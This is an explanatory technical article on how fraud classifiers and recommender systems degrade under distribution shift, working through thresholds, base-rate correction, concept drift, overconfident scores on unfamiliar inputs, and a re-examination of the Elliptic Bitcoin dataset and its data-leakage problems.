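# How fraud classifiers and recommender systems fail outside the task they were trained on

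## What fraud classifiers and recommender systems are trained to do

A fraud classifier scores each payment by how likely it is to be fraudulent. Banks and card processors use the scores to decide which payments to allow, which to refuse and which to send to a person for review. *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating fraud investigations, reports that worldwide losses to credit card fraud exceeded 12.5 billion US dollars in 2024. A recommender system ranks items for a user by predicted responses such as clicks, watch time or purchases. It fills social media feeds, the home screens of streaming services and the product rows of online shops.

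Fraud classifiers and recommender systems are both narrow AI, which here means systems built and trained for one task, with no competence claimed outside it. The international standard for AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), similarly defines narrow AI as a system focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem. It contrasts this with general AI, which handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that a narrow system "captures a correspondingly very limited body of knowledge". Both that report and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leave the risks of narrow AI aside, and the latter gives self-driving cars as an example of what it excludes. The 2025 report still acknowledges that narrow systems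 can matter a good deal for safety, and it draws on evidence about them.

### From a card payment to an alert

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a fraud-detection system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs every day. Suppose someone pays €180 at an online electronics shop. The payment arrives as raw fields for the merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time. Within a few milliseconds, a server checks that the card is active and that the balance covers the amount. Hand-written blocking rules then refuse any payment that looks plainly fraudulent, such as one made on an unsecured website. The processor authorises the payment if it passes both stages.

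In this system the classifier runs only after authorisation. Software first computes the cardholder's average spending, the number of payments that day and the location of recent purchases, none of which are in the raw fields. It combines these with the raw fields in one list, the feature vector. The vector might show that the €180 payment is four times the cardholder's usual amount and the third purchase of the day. Hand-written scoring rules give the vector one score, for example 0.95 if the previous payment took place on another continent less than an hour before. The classifier gives it a separate score, an estimate of the probability of fraud that it learned to make from past payments with known outcomes.

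Investigators can check only a limited number of payments a day, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues model the alerts as the *k* highest-scoring payments, where *k* is the number investigators can check. An investigator phones the cardholder, records the payment as genuine or fraudulent, and blocks the card if it was fraud. Most payments never lead to a phone call and count as genuine unless the cardholder disputes them within a period such as a month. The classifier therefore learns mostly from delayed labels, which are outcomes that become known only weeks or months after the decision. Nobody may ever learn whether a payment refused by the blocking rules was fraudulent, a problem known as selective labels. Some operators also have analysts check a random sample of payments, which, according to *FAA Framework*, is crucial for finding fraud patterns that existing models miss.

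*ARMS* (2020) describes a system in which a model produces a score between 0 and 1, and a set of rules uses the score and the payment's features to choose one of three actions: accept, alert or decline. A high score can therefore cause a false decline, in which the system refuses a legitimate payment as suspected fraud. In the retail-banking process in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020), the bank sends the alert to the customer first, and specialists take over if the customer doesn't respond. So a score of 0.82 might lead to a text message at one bank and a refused card at another. The prediction and the action are separate parts of the design, and either can be wrong when the other is right.

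### From a user's history to a ranked feed

The social network X is a convenient example of a recommender because it published the code behind its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The feed's raw data are a user's past behaviour, including likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes (Heise, *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*).

When the user opens the app, the system first collects candidates, meaning posts that could appear. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a retrieval model finds others elsewhere on the network. A ranking model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability of more than a dozen reactions. Some are welcome, such as a like, a reply, a share or a long pause over the post. Others are signs of annoyance: "not interested", a block, a mute, a report. The system multiplies each probability by a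 weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u, i)$$

where $u$ is the user, $i$ the post, $a$ a reaction and $w_a$ its weight. Posts with high scores go to the top.

Suppose a recommender gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. Another post, with a 20% chance of a like, a 0.1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a block, scores 0.20 + 0.01 − 0.025 = 0.185. The first post draws more replies and blocks, and it ranks higher although the user is half as likely to like it. This could happen even if the model predicted every probability exactly, because people chose to weight a reply ten times as heavily as a like.

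According to X (2026), engineers ported the ranking model's transformer code from Grok-1, a general-purpose language model, and adapted it for recommendation. The ranking model is still narrow AI in the sense used here, because it predicts what a user will do with a post.

### The training rule

Fraud classifiers and recommenders get their predictions in much the same way. Engineers take a log of $N$ past cases. Each case has inputs $x_i$ (the feature vector of a payment, or a user's history together with a post) and an outcome $y_i$ (fraud or not, click or no click). They choose a loss $L$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ until the average loss over the log is as small as they can make it:

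$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The loss is 0.11 for a fraud scored 0.9, 4.6 for a fraud scored 0.01, and 0.01 for a legitimate payment scored 0.01. Under this loss, the best possible score for any input is the true share of fraud among payments with that input, which is why operators can read the output as a probability.

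All this assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses the standard term for this assumption, "i.i.d.", or independent and identically distributed, which means that each example is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. If tomorrow's payments also come from that distribution, the average loss on a large set of logged payments that engineers kept out of training is a good estimate of tomorrow's average loss. If they don't, that average still measures performance on the logged payments but may be a poor estimate of performance on any others.

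Large errors on rare kinds of payment in the log also have little effect on the average loss. Suppose 100 payments out of a million come from a new type of merchant, and the model is badly wrong on every one, with a loss of 4.6 each. These errors add only 0.00046 to the average, so training does little to correct them. Merchant types absent from the log don't affect the average at all.

### Thresholds and error rates

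To act on a score, the operator needs a threshold, the score above which a payment is declined or sent for review. Take 1,000 payments, of which 20 are fraudulent (a far higher share than a real card network would see, but it keeps the numbers readable), and suppose that a threshold of 0.5 gives this result:

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 950 | 955 |
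| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of the table.

- Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent: 15/45, or 33%.
- Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that are flagged: 15/20, or 75%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate payments that are flagged: 30/980, or 3.1%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which comes to 0.46.

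Accuracy is nearly useless for evaluating a fraud classifier. The model in the table classifies 965 of 1,000 payments correctly, while a model that flags nothing classifies 980 correctly.

Suppose the operator then raises the threshold to 0.8, leaving 10 frauds and 5 legitimate payments above it. Precision doubles to 67% and the false-positive rate drops to 0.5%, but recall falls to 50%, so the number of missed frauds rises from 5 to 10. F1 rises to 0.57. Whether the operator is better off depends on how bad a missed fraud is compared with an annoyed customer, and F1 measures neither.

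When investigators can check only *k* alerts a day, the threshold is the score of that day's *k*-th riskiest payment. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues criticise much of the research literature for using global measures of ranking quality. They argue that these measures don't account for how few alerts anyone can check, and that companies care most about how many of those alerts are real. A drawback of a fixed *k* is that the number of alerts stays the same even on a day with twice as much fraud.

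### Narrow data and a narrow objective

A narrow system can fail because its data cover only some of the situations in which it will be used, or because its objective is too limited. A classifier trained on in-store payments in Belgium has no examples of online payments in Brazil, and a recommender has no history for a user who joined this morning, a problem known as cold start. The objective is limited because the model is trained to predict only a fraud label or a click, even if the operator or user cares about something else.

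A fraud classifier trained on a correct label for every payment anyone will ever make would no longer be limited by narrow data, but it would still output only the probability of a fraud label. It would not estimate whether a customer will switch banks after a refused payment. It would also miss any fraud that its labels leave out. *FAA Framework* defines credit card fraud as unauthorised use of funds, but a cardholder who falls for a fake web shop authorises the payment. If the bank doesn't record such cases as fraud, a classifier that predicts the labels perfectly will score them as legitimate, which is correct under its training rule.

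Recommenders often use clicks as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity optimised in place of what the designer or user wants. More click data improves the click predictions but doesn't show whether people were glad they clicked. An objective that covers more kinds of behaviour also doesn't make up for limited data. X's ranking model predicts blocks and reports as well as likes, but it learns all of them from the behaviour of people who already use X.

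### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Write $X$ for the inputs (no connection with the social network) and $Y$ for the outcome. The chance of seeing a given input together with a given outcome splits up in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

$P(X)$ is the mix of payments, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is how likely each type of payment is to be fraudulent. $P(Y)$ is the overall share of fraud, also called the base rate, and $P(X \mid Y)$ is what fraudulent and legitimate payments look like. The kinds of shift differ in which of these quantities changes.

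| | What changes | What stays fixed | A payment example | A recommendation example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | School holidays bring more hotel bookings, each as risky as before | A video service launches on televisions and gains many family viewers, who click as such viewers always did |
| Base-rate shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | A gang buys a batch of stolen cards, and fraud by the usual methods doubles | A shop moves its recommendations down the page, and clicks fall by half on everything |
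| Concept drift | $P(Y \mid X)$, and $P(X \mid Y)$ with it | Neither conditional | A tiny online payment used to mean a thief testing a card, until cheap trial subscriptions made it ordinary | The same viewing history predicts a click on a Christmas film in December and none in January |

The shop example fits base-rate shift almost exactly, because clicks are rare and halving them hardly changes what the unclicked items look like.

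Covariate shift can make a model's scores less accurate by moving traffic from inputs that are common in the log to inputs that are rare there. A real model approximates $P(Y \mid X)$ well where the log has many examples and badly where it has few. A perfect model's scores would stay accurate, because covariate shift leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged.

To separate base-rate shift from concept drift, it helps to write Bayes' theorem as odds:

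$$\frac{P(\text{fraud} \mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{fraud})}{P(x \mid \text{legitimate})} \times \frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{legitimate})}$$

A base-rate shift changes only the last factor. This alters $P(Y \mid X)$, but it multiplies the odds for every payment by the same number, so an operator who knows the new share of fraud can correct the scores with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. Concept drift changes the middle factor by different amounts for different payments, so no single multiplier can correct the scores. *Shift Happens* describes this kind of change as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed in an unknown way. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that researchers have studied covariate shift and base-rate shift so much because something stays fixed in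 each, which makes the mathematics manageable.

Covariate shift is easy to find in real payments. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, studied Belgian face-to-face card payments over the 92 days from March to May 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a model on 20,000 payments from each day to predict which day a payment came from, then tested it on 5,000 more from each. High accuracy means that payments on the two days differ. The days fell into four groups that matched the calendar almost perfectly: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays.

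They then gave a fraud classifier the day's group as an extra input. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds, rose only slightly on average, from 0.199 to 0.204. It improved in three of the five test weeks and got worse in two, and they suspect that the gain might vanish with better features. The inputs clearly change from one weekend to the next, but the experiment gives little sign that this change hurt the classifier's performance much.

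The name of a shift also depends on what counts as an input. If the recommender in the table has no access to the date, the Christmas film is a case of concept drift. If $X$ includes the month, each input keeps the same meaning, but the mix of inputs changes over the year.

The literature uses these terms differently. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in $P(X,Y)$, "real drift" for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, and "virtual drift" for a change in $P(X)$ alone. Its card-fraud example classifies holiday spending as real drift and new criminal tactics as virtual drift, which seems backwards by the paper's own definitions. But actual events rarely fit just one category. December brings more large payments to toy shops, which changes $P(X)$. Because nearly all the extra payments are genuine, the chance that any given one of these payments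 is fraud also falls, which changes $P(Y \mid X)$.

### Why an unfamiliar input can get a confident score

The training loss is an average over logged inputs. It does not require the model to return a score that indicates uncertainty for a payment unlike any in the log, so the score for such a payment is whatever the fitted formula gives.

A one-input model is enough to see it. Suppose a bank trains a classifier on payments of up to €500, and the fit comes out as

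$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.01 \times \text{amount} - 6)}}$$

A payment of €100 scores 0.7% and one of €500 scores 27%, the highest score the model gives within the range of its training data. A payment of €2,000, four times the largest payment in training, scores 99.9999%. Inputs that lower the score can also push it to an extreme. If long-standing accounts had less fraud in the log, an account older than any in the log can score close to zero, even on the day a thief takes it over.

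Hein and colleagues proved that neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, become almost 100% confident about almost any input if it is scaled up far enough. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, the gap between the network's outputs for two classes changes linearly with $\alpha$, and the conversion to probabilities turns a growing gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. The proof requires that the linear function in a region not be the same for two classes, and Hein and colleagues think an ordinary trained network is very unlikely to violate this condition. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards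 doesn't help, and neither does refusing to decide when confidence is low, because confidence is high in these cases.

The theorem carries over to payments only partly, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Amounts and transaction counts can, but the hour of the day can't, and engineers often cap amounts or take logarithms. Many fraud classifiers also aren't neural networks. Lucas and colleagues call the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, the most used model in card-fraud detection. A decision tree tests conditions such as whether the amount is above €480. If that is the highest threshold for the amount, a payment of €50,000 gets the same score as an otherwise identical payment of €490. The model's confidence therefore doesn't keep rising with the amount, but the score also doesn't show that the larger payment is unusual.

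Other designs do become less confident far from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from the training examples, return to equal probabilities for all classes there. With two classes, that means a fraud score of about 0.5, which is far above the score of a normal payment and would probably set off an alert. They also trained ordinary networks to give even probabilities on noise images, which lowered confidence on unrelated pictures without hurting accuracy on the original task. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class to the model and proves that, in ReLU networks, this class comes to score higher than the original ones as inputs move away from the training data.

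These results concern inputs that are geometrically far from the training data. But an unfamiliar payment often has ordinary values in every field, such as the amount and the hour, in a combination that the log doesn't contain. Two classifiers with the same average loss can score that payment at 2% and at 90%, and the log has no example that would show which score is more accurate.

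## When the amount or kind of fraud changes

When only the base rate shifts, a classifier's precision changes but its recall doesn't. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of fraudulent payments and 0.1% of legitimate ones. If a million payments include 2,000 frauds, it flags 1,600 of them and 998 legitimate payments. Then the police break up a large gang, and the next million payments include only 200 frauds, of the same kinds and in the same proportions as before. The classifier still flags 80% of the frauds and 0.1% of the legitimate payments.

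| | 2,000 frauds per million | 200 frauds per million |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 1,600 | 160 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 998 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 62% | 14% |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

An investigator who used to find fraud in about three alerts out of five now finds it in one out of seven, although the classifier is exactly as good as before at telling the two kinds of payment apart. If $\pi$ is the share of fraud, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

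$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

*Transfer Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Siblini, Coter and colleagues, 2021), which describes a project at the payment processor Worldline, mentions that contracts can require a minimum performance, such as a precision above one third. The classifier in the example would breach such a contract if fraud fell below about 625 cases per million payments.

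A drop in precision or F1 isn't enough to show that a classifier has become worse at recognising fraud. Recall and the false-positive rate are more informative, because each is calculated from only one class. If only the base rate changes, fraudulent and legitimate payments each look as they did before, so the same share of each scores above any fixed threshold, and both rates stay the same apart from chance. If either rate changes a lot at a fixed threshold, something other than the base rate has changed.

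### Correcting the scores or the threshold

If the new share of fraud is $\pi'$, the Bayes correction turns an old score $p$ into a probability $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the example, the last factor is almost exactly 0.1. A score of 0.9 originally meant odds of 9 to 1 that a payment was fraudulent. The corrected odds are 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%. For a score of 0.5, the corrected probability is 9%.

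The operator can also leave the scores alone and move the threshold. Suppose a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and a payment has probability $p$ of being fraudulent. Flagging it is worthwhile if the expected cost of ignoring it, $9p$, exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, $1-p$, which is true when $p$ is above 0.1. After the fall in fraud, a payment with a true probability of 0.1 has an uncorrected score of about 0.53. An operator who keeps the old threshold of 0.1 will flag some payments that have only a 1% chance of being fraudulent.

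The correction doesn't restore both a precision of 62% and a recall of 80%. A higher threshold raises precision but lowers recall. The correction moves every score in the same direction and keeps the scores in order, so neither it nor a new threshold improves the ranking. Investigators who check only the *k* highest-scoring payments each day will see the same payments with or without the correction.

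Knowing $\pi'$ is also harder than it sounds, since the labels arrive weeks late. One option is to work backwards from the share of payments that the classifier flags, $q$. This share is $\pi' r + (1-\pi')f$, so

$$\pi' = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

With 1,160 alerts per million payments, the formula gives 0.0002, or 200 frauds per million, which is correct. But if the false-positive rate has risen unnoticed from 0.1% to 0.12%, there will be about 1,360 alerts, and the formula will give 450 frauds per million, more than twice the true number. The estimate depends on $r$ and $f$ having stayed the same, which the operator can't yet check.

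### A dark market closes

Much of the research on sudden changes in financial crime uses a set of Bitcoin transactions that Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) released in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* with Elliptic, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions for signs of crime. The Elliptic data contain 203,769 transactions at 49 time steps, about two weeks apart. Each step contains transactions that appeared within three hours of one another. The task resembles fraud detection, but the labels record the kind of entity that sent the money. Transactions sent by scams, ransomware or Ponzi schemes, for example, are illicit, while those sent by entities such as exchanges or miners are licit. There are 4,545 illicit and 42,019 licit transactions, and the rest are unlabelled.

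Every transaction has 166 features. The first 94 describe the transaction itself, including its fee and its number of inputs and outputs. The other 72 summarise its neighbours, the transactions that its bitcoins came from or went to next. Weber and colleagues trained several models on the first 34 steps and tested them on the last 15. Such a test, in which all training data precede all test data, is called a temporal split. Their graph convolutional network is a neural network that repeatedly mixes each transaction's features with those of its neighbours, and a variant of it adds a shortcut from the raw features to the output. These are the scores on illicit transactions, for models given all the features:

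| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.956 | 0.670 | 0.788 |
| Graph network with shortcut | 0.812 | 0.623 | 0.705 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.694 | 0.617 | 0.653 |
| Graph network | 0.812 | 0.512 | 0.628 |
| Logistic regression | 0.404 | 0.593 | 0.481 |

*When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026) re-examines these data but misreports the original scores, giving 0.64 for the random forest and 0.70 for the graph network. The 0.70 probably belongs to the variant with the shortcut, which one of the 2019 tables labels simply "GCN". The mistake makes the graph network look better than the random forest, and Maganti then presents the opposite ranking as a new discovery, although Weber and colleagues had already reported in their abstract that the random forest was superior.

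A dark market suddenly closed at step 43, during the test period, and all the models in the 2019 study did poorly from then on. Weber and colleagues also retrained the random forest after every test step, assuming that the step's true labels were available immediately, although a real operator would get them late. The retrained forest still didn't reliably find the new illicit transactions. Over the whole test period, a graph network that updates its weights from one step to the next reached an F1 of 0.720, only slightly above the 0.705 of the variant with the shortcut.

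### Testing the base-rate explanation

Maganti attributes the collapse to base-rate shift. Illicit transactions made up 11.6% of the labelled transactions in training and 11.1% at step 42, then 1.8% at step 43 and 0.3% at step 46. On this account, the models had learned a threshold suited to the old base rate, so recall fell while precision held up.

This gets the effect of a base-rate shift the wrong way round. A frozen threshold leaves each kind of transaction on the side where it was before, so recall should stay put and precision should fall. The per-step results in the same paper, for a graph network called GraphSAGE, show both of them falling. (The first three precision values below follow from the F1 and recall that the paper gives.)

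| Step | Illicit share | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 0.834 | 0.74 | 0.784 |
| 38 | 14.7% | 0.577 | 0.46 | 0.510 |
| 42 | 11.1% | 0.360 | 0.33 | 0.346 |
| 43 | 1.8% | 0.056 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 49 | 11.8% | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.027 |

Recall fell by more than half between steps 35 and 42, before the market closed. The illicit share was still close to its training level during those steps, so the base rate can't explain the drop.

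The change in base rate accounts for part of the drop in F1. The values for step 42 imply a false-positive rate of about 9%. If only the base rate had changed at step 43, precision would have fallen to about 7% and F1 to 0.11. F1 actually fell to 0.016, so the base rate may explain around two thirds of the drop at that step. At step 49, however, the illicit share was back at 11.8%. F1 should have recovered to about 0.35, but it was 0.027.

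The results at step 49 also contradict Maganti's claim that the model more or less stopped predicting fraud. The model's recall and precision at that step imply that it flagged about 24% of the labelled transactions. Only 2% of the flagged transactions were illicit, compared with 11.8% expected from a random selection. The false-positive rate had risen from 9% to about 26%.

A better threshold would not have made the model useful. Average precision, which summarises how well a model ranks illicit transactions above licit ones, was 0.031 over steps 43 to 49. A random ranking scores about the same as the illicit share, which Maganti puts at 3.3% for these steps. Even the best threshold for the period gave an F1 of only 0.068, about the same as flagging every transaction. If only the illicit share had changed, the ranking would have stayed useful.

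Maganti offers two further pieces of evidence, but neither is strong. The first is that a statistical measure of the distance between the features in each test step and those in training hardly changed at step 43. But the measure covers all transactions, and so few were illicit by then that even a complete change in their features would barely affect it. The second is that temperature scaling, a standard way of adjusting a model's confidence, didn't help. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant, so a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and no transaction crosses a threshold placed there. A base-rate correction could still help, because it adds a constant to the logarithm of the odds, which does move scores across the threshold.

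It seems more likely that the illicit transactions themselves had changed. When a market closes, its transactions disappear and the remaining illicit ones come from a different mix of scams, ransomware and other sources. The typical illicit transaction therefore looks different even if no criminal has adopted a new method. This is concept drift on top of the base-rate shift.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the per-step numbers. Maganti counts only 18, 14, 4 and 3 illicit transactions in steps 43 to 46. With three, a single extra detection raises recall by 33 percentage points. The paper's recall for step 46 is 0.013, but the lowest possible average above zero over ten runs with three illicit transactions is 0.033. The illicit counts for the 15 test steps add up to 1,044, while the paper's totals for the dataset imply 1,083. The per-step table also seems to describe a weaker version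 of GraphSAGE than the main results. Recall in the table averages 0.542 over steps 35 to 42 and 0.087 afterwards, while recall in the main results is 0.670 over the whole test period.

The collapse itself is better supported, because Weber and colleagues observed it with every method they tried and Maganti found it again with a random forest. The low counts also help explain why retraining didn't work, since a forest retrained after step 44 has thousands of old illicit examples to learn from and only a few dozen new ones.

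The dates in Maganti's paper are also wrong. It places the test period in early 2019 and mentions the falling cryptocurrency prices of 2018 and 2019 as one cause of the decline in fraud. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, matched the transactions to the public Bitcoin ledger and found that the test period ran from 31 March to 2 October 2017. If the steps are evenly spaced, the market closed around mid-July 2017.

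### When information leaks into the test

Data leakage occurs when a test includes information that would not have been available at the time of prediction. It usually makes a model look better than it is. Graph networks are especially prone to it because researchers often train them on the whole graph, including the test transactions, and hide only the test labels.

Maganti measured the effect of this leak on GraphSAGE by training it ten times on the whole graph and ten times on the first 34 steps alone, with the same settings and random seeds. The leak unexpectedly lowered F1, from 0.689 without the test transactions to 0.294 with the whole graph. Maganti attributes this to information flowing from test transactions to training transactions along the edges between them, but Weber and colleagues state that no edge connects two time steps, and Maganti repeats this elsewhere in the paper.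 The remaining explanation is batch normalisation, a step inside the network that rescales features using the average and spread of all the transactions it processes together. With the whole graph loaded, those averages mix the two periods, which may have harmed the model.

Leakage also inflated the score of a hybrid model that Maganti described in earlier drafts. The hybrid was a random forest that received each transaction's raw features along with GraphSAGE's internal representation of the transaction. Its F1 was 0.807 when GraphSAGE had processed the whole graph in training, and 0.699 when GraphSAGE had processed only the training steps. A random forest with only the raw features scored higher than both, at 0.821.

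The paper reports that GraphSAGE works better with randomly rewired edges (F1 of 0.380) than with the real ones (0.290), but this is weak evidence that real transaction links are harmful. The 0.290 is almost exactly the score of the network trained on the whole graph, whereas the same architecture reached 0.689 when trained only on the training steps. The experiment therefore probably shows how rewiring affects a badly trained network.

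The stricter tests that Maganti calls leakage-free still leak information, because all of them, including those behind the 0.821 for the random forest and the 0.689 for GraphSAGE, use Elliptic's original features. Liang and colleagues explain the problem through an audit in which Šafář and colleagues worked out how Elliptic had computed most of these anonymised features. Most of the supposedly local features summarise the addresses in a transaction (an address is roughly Bitcoin's equivalent of an account number), and Elliptic had calculated these summaries using data that extended past the training period.

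Suppose an address belongs to a dark market and takes part in 50 transactions, 30 in the training period and 20 in the test period. All 50 carry the same summary value, such as the total the address ever received. A random forest can learn to associate that total with the label "illicit" and so classify the 20 later transactions correctly without learning anything general about illicit payments. This could also explain part of the collapse at step 43. Once the market had closed, transactions from its known addresses would have stopped, leaving few that the forest could identify this way.

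Liang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Khaleghpour and McKinney, who built new graph features for the Elliptic data using only links that existed at the time of each transaction, so later links couldn't leak into them. A random forest had an average precision of 0.54 with the original features and 0.05 with the new ones alone. Adding the new features to the original ones made no difference. This doesn't prove that leakage produced the 0.54, since the original features also contain legitimate information about each transaction.

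Maganti introduced another leak by using F1 on the test period to decide when to stop training the neural networks. This affects GraphSAGE and the other networks but not the random forest.

### Elliptic++ with the leaks closed

Classifying addresses instead of transactions is one way to avoid repeated addresses, since each address then appears only once. Elliptic++, an extension of the original data, has 265,354 labelled addresses, about 5.4% of them illicit. Each address has 55 features, such as the total amount sent and the first and last blocks (batches of transactions on the Bitcoin ledger) in which it was active. On the test that came with the data, a random forest reached an F1 of about 0.85.

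That test had two flaws. It divided the addresses by their position in the file, so training and test addresses came from the same periods. Each feature also covered all of an address's activity in the data, including later activity. To fix the second flaw, Liang and colleagues had to work out exactly how to calculate the features, because the release only described them in words. They linked the anonymised transactions to the public ledger, recalculated all 55 features, and matched the released values for at least 99.9% of the addresses. Then they trained on addresses that first appeared by 18 March 2017, tested on those that first appeared from 31 March onwards, and removed all activity after the cutoff from the training addresses' features.

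| Test | Random forest: precision | Recall | F1 | Logistic regression: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split and features | 0.916 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.110 |
| Temporal split, original features | 0.381 | 0.196 | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| Temporal split, recalculated features | 0.407 | 0.228 | 0.291 | 0.285 |

The random forest lost most of its performance when the training and test data were split by time. Recalculating the features made little difference because it changed them for only 1.45% of the training addresses. Most addresses were active too briefly for their history to extend past the cutoff. The rise from 0.257 to 0.291 is probably noise, since it is about the size of the standard deviation between random seeds (0.035 in the temporal test with the original features).

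Base-rate shift can't explain the fall, since the illicit share was 5.4% in the training period and 5.3% in the test period. A model trained on other addresses from the same weeks can match a new address to patterns typical of those weeks. Without those examples, the random forest finds fewer than a quarter of the illicit addresses. Logistic regression, which fits much simpler patterns, did very poorly on the original test but now does as well as the forest. Anyone choosing a model by the original scores would have picked the forest for an advantage that disappears on future data.

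Some of what the forest learned still applies. With 5.3% of addresses illicit, a precision of 0.407 is nearly eight times better than picking at random, which could help an investigator with a long list of addresses. The result is also an average over six months that include the dark market's closure, so performance may have been better before July and worse afterwards.

### Card payments over time

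Card fraud classifiers appear to degrade less, at least over a few months. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a random forest on the first 60% of IEEE-CIS, a public set of payment records with fraud labels, and tested it on four later windows of 59,054 payments each. Ozechi measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. A change in the fraud rate alone doesn't affect ROC-AUC, so it suits this question better than F1 does. ROC-AUC fell in only one window, by a statistically insignificant 0.004, and was slightly higher in the other three than in the training period.

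Between 54% and 70% of the 376 input features had a significantly different distribution in the later windows. This looks like a harmless covariate shift.

The finding has weaknesses. A random forest normally does much better on the payments it learned from than on new ones, so it's odd that performance wasn't higher in the training period, unless that score came from held-out payments. Ozechi also checked for concept drift by training a classifier to tell the training period from each later window, first without the fraud labels and then with them. Accuracy was about 70% with or without the labels. But only 3% to 4% of these payments are fraudulent, so even a large change in what fraud looks like might hardly affect that accuracy. ROC-AUC is also a global measure of the kind that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues criticise.

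A second model in the same study, an Isolation Forest, did get worse. This type of model uses no fraud labels. It splits payments up at random and gives the highest scores to unusual ones, which take only a few splits to separate from the rest. Its F1 fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last, while the share of fraud fell from 4.32% to 3.75%. The effect of the lower share can be roughly estimated with the arithmetic from the start of this section. If precision and recall were both 0.27 in the first window, it would have reduced F1 only to about 0.26.

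An outdated model doesn't explain much of the decline either. Ozechi also trained Isolation Forests on each of the later windows, and none scored above 0.22 on the last window, not even the one trained on it. Perhaps the later frauds stood out less from ordinary payments. A classifier trained on fraud labels can still catch such frauds if they resemble earlier ones, which may be why the random forest held up.

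Performance can also vary a lot from week to week without any lasting trend. In their Belgian study, Lucas and colleagues trained a new fraud classifier for each of five consecutive test weeks. Each model learned from seven days of in-store payments, and the test week began seven days later to allow for the time investigators need to check alerts. Without the day's calendar group as an input, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.190, 0.288, 0.131, 0.256 and 0.131. The highest score was more than twice the lowest, even though the gap between training and testing was the same each time.

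The ROC-AUC in those weeks ranged from 0.914 to 0.969, and its lowest value came in the fourth week, which had the second-best precision-recall result. This may be because the precision-recall curve, unlike the ROC-AUC, depends on how much fraud there is in a given week. An operator who watched only one of these measures could easily mistake an ordinary bad week for the start of a decline, or miss a real decline.

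### Moving a classifier to another channel or country

A bank faces a larger change when it starts to handle a new kind of payment than when a few months pass. Siblini and colleagues studied two such moves, from online payments to payments at physical terminals and from one country to another. The task stays the same and the inputs are similar, but customers have different habits and fraudsters use different techniques. Their data covered 183 days, with about 140 million payments in the original setting and 60 million in the new one. Roughly one payment in a thousand was fraudulent, and each payment had about 20 features.

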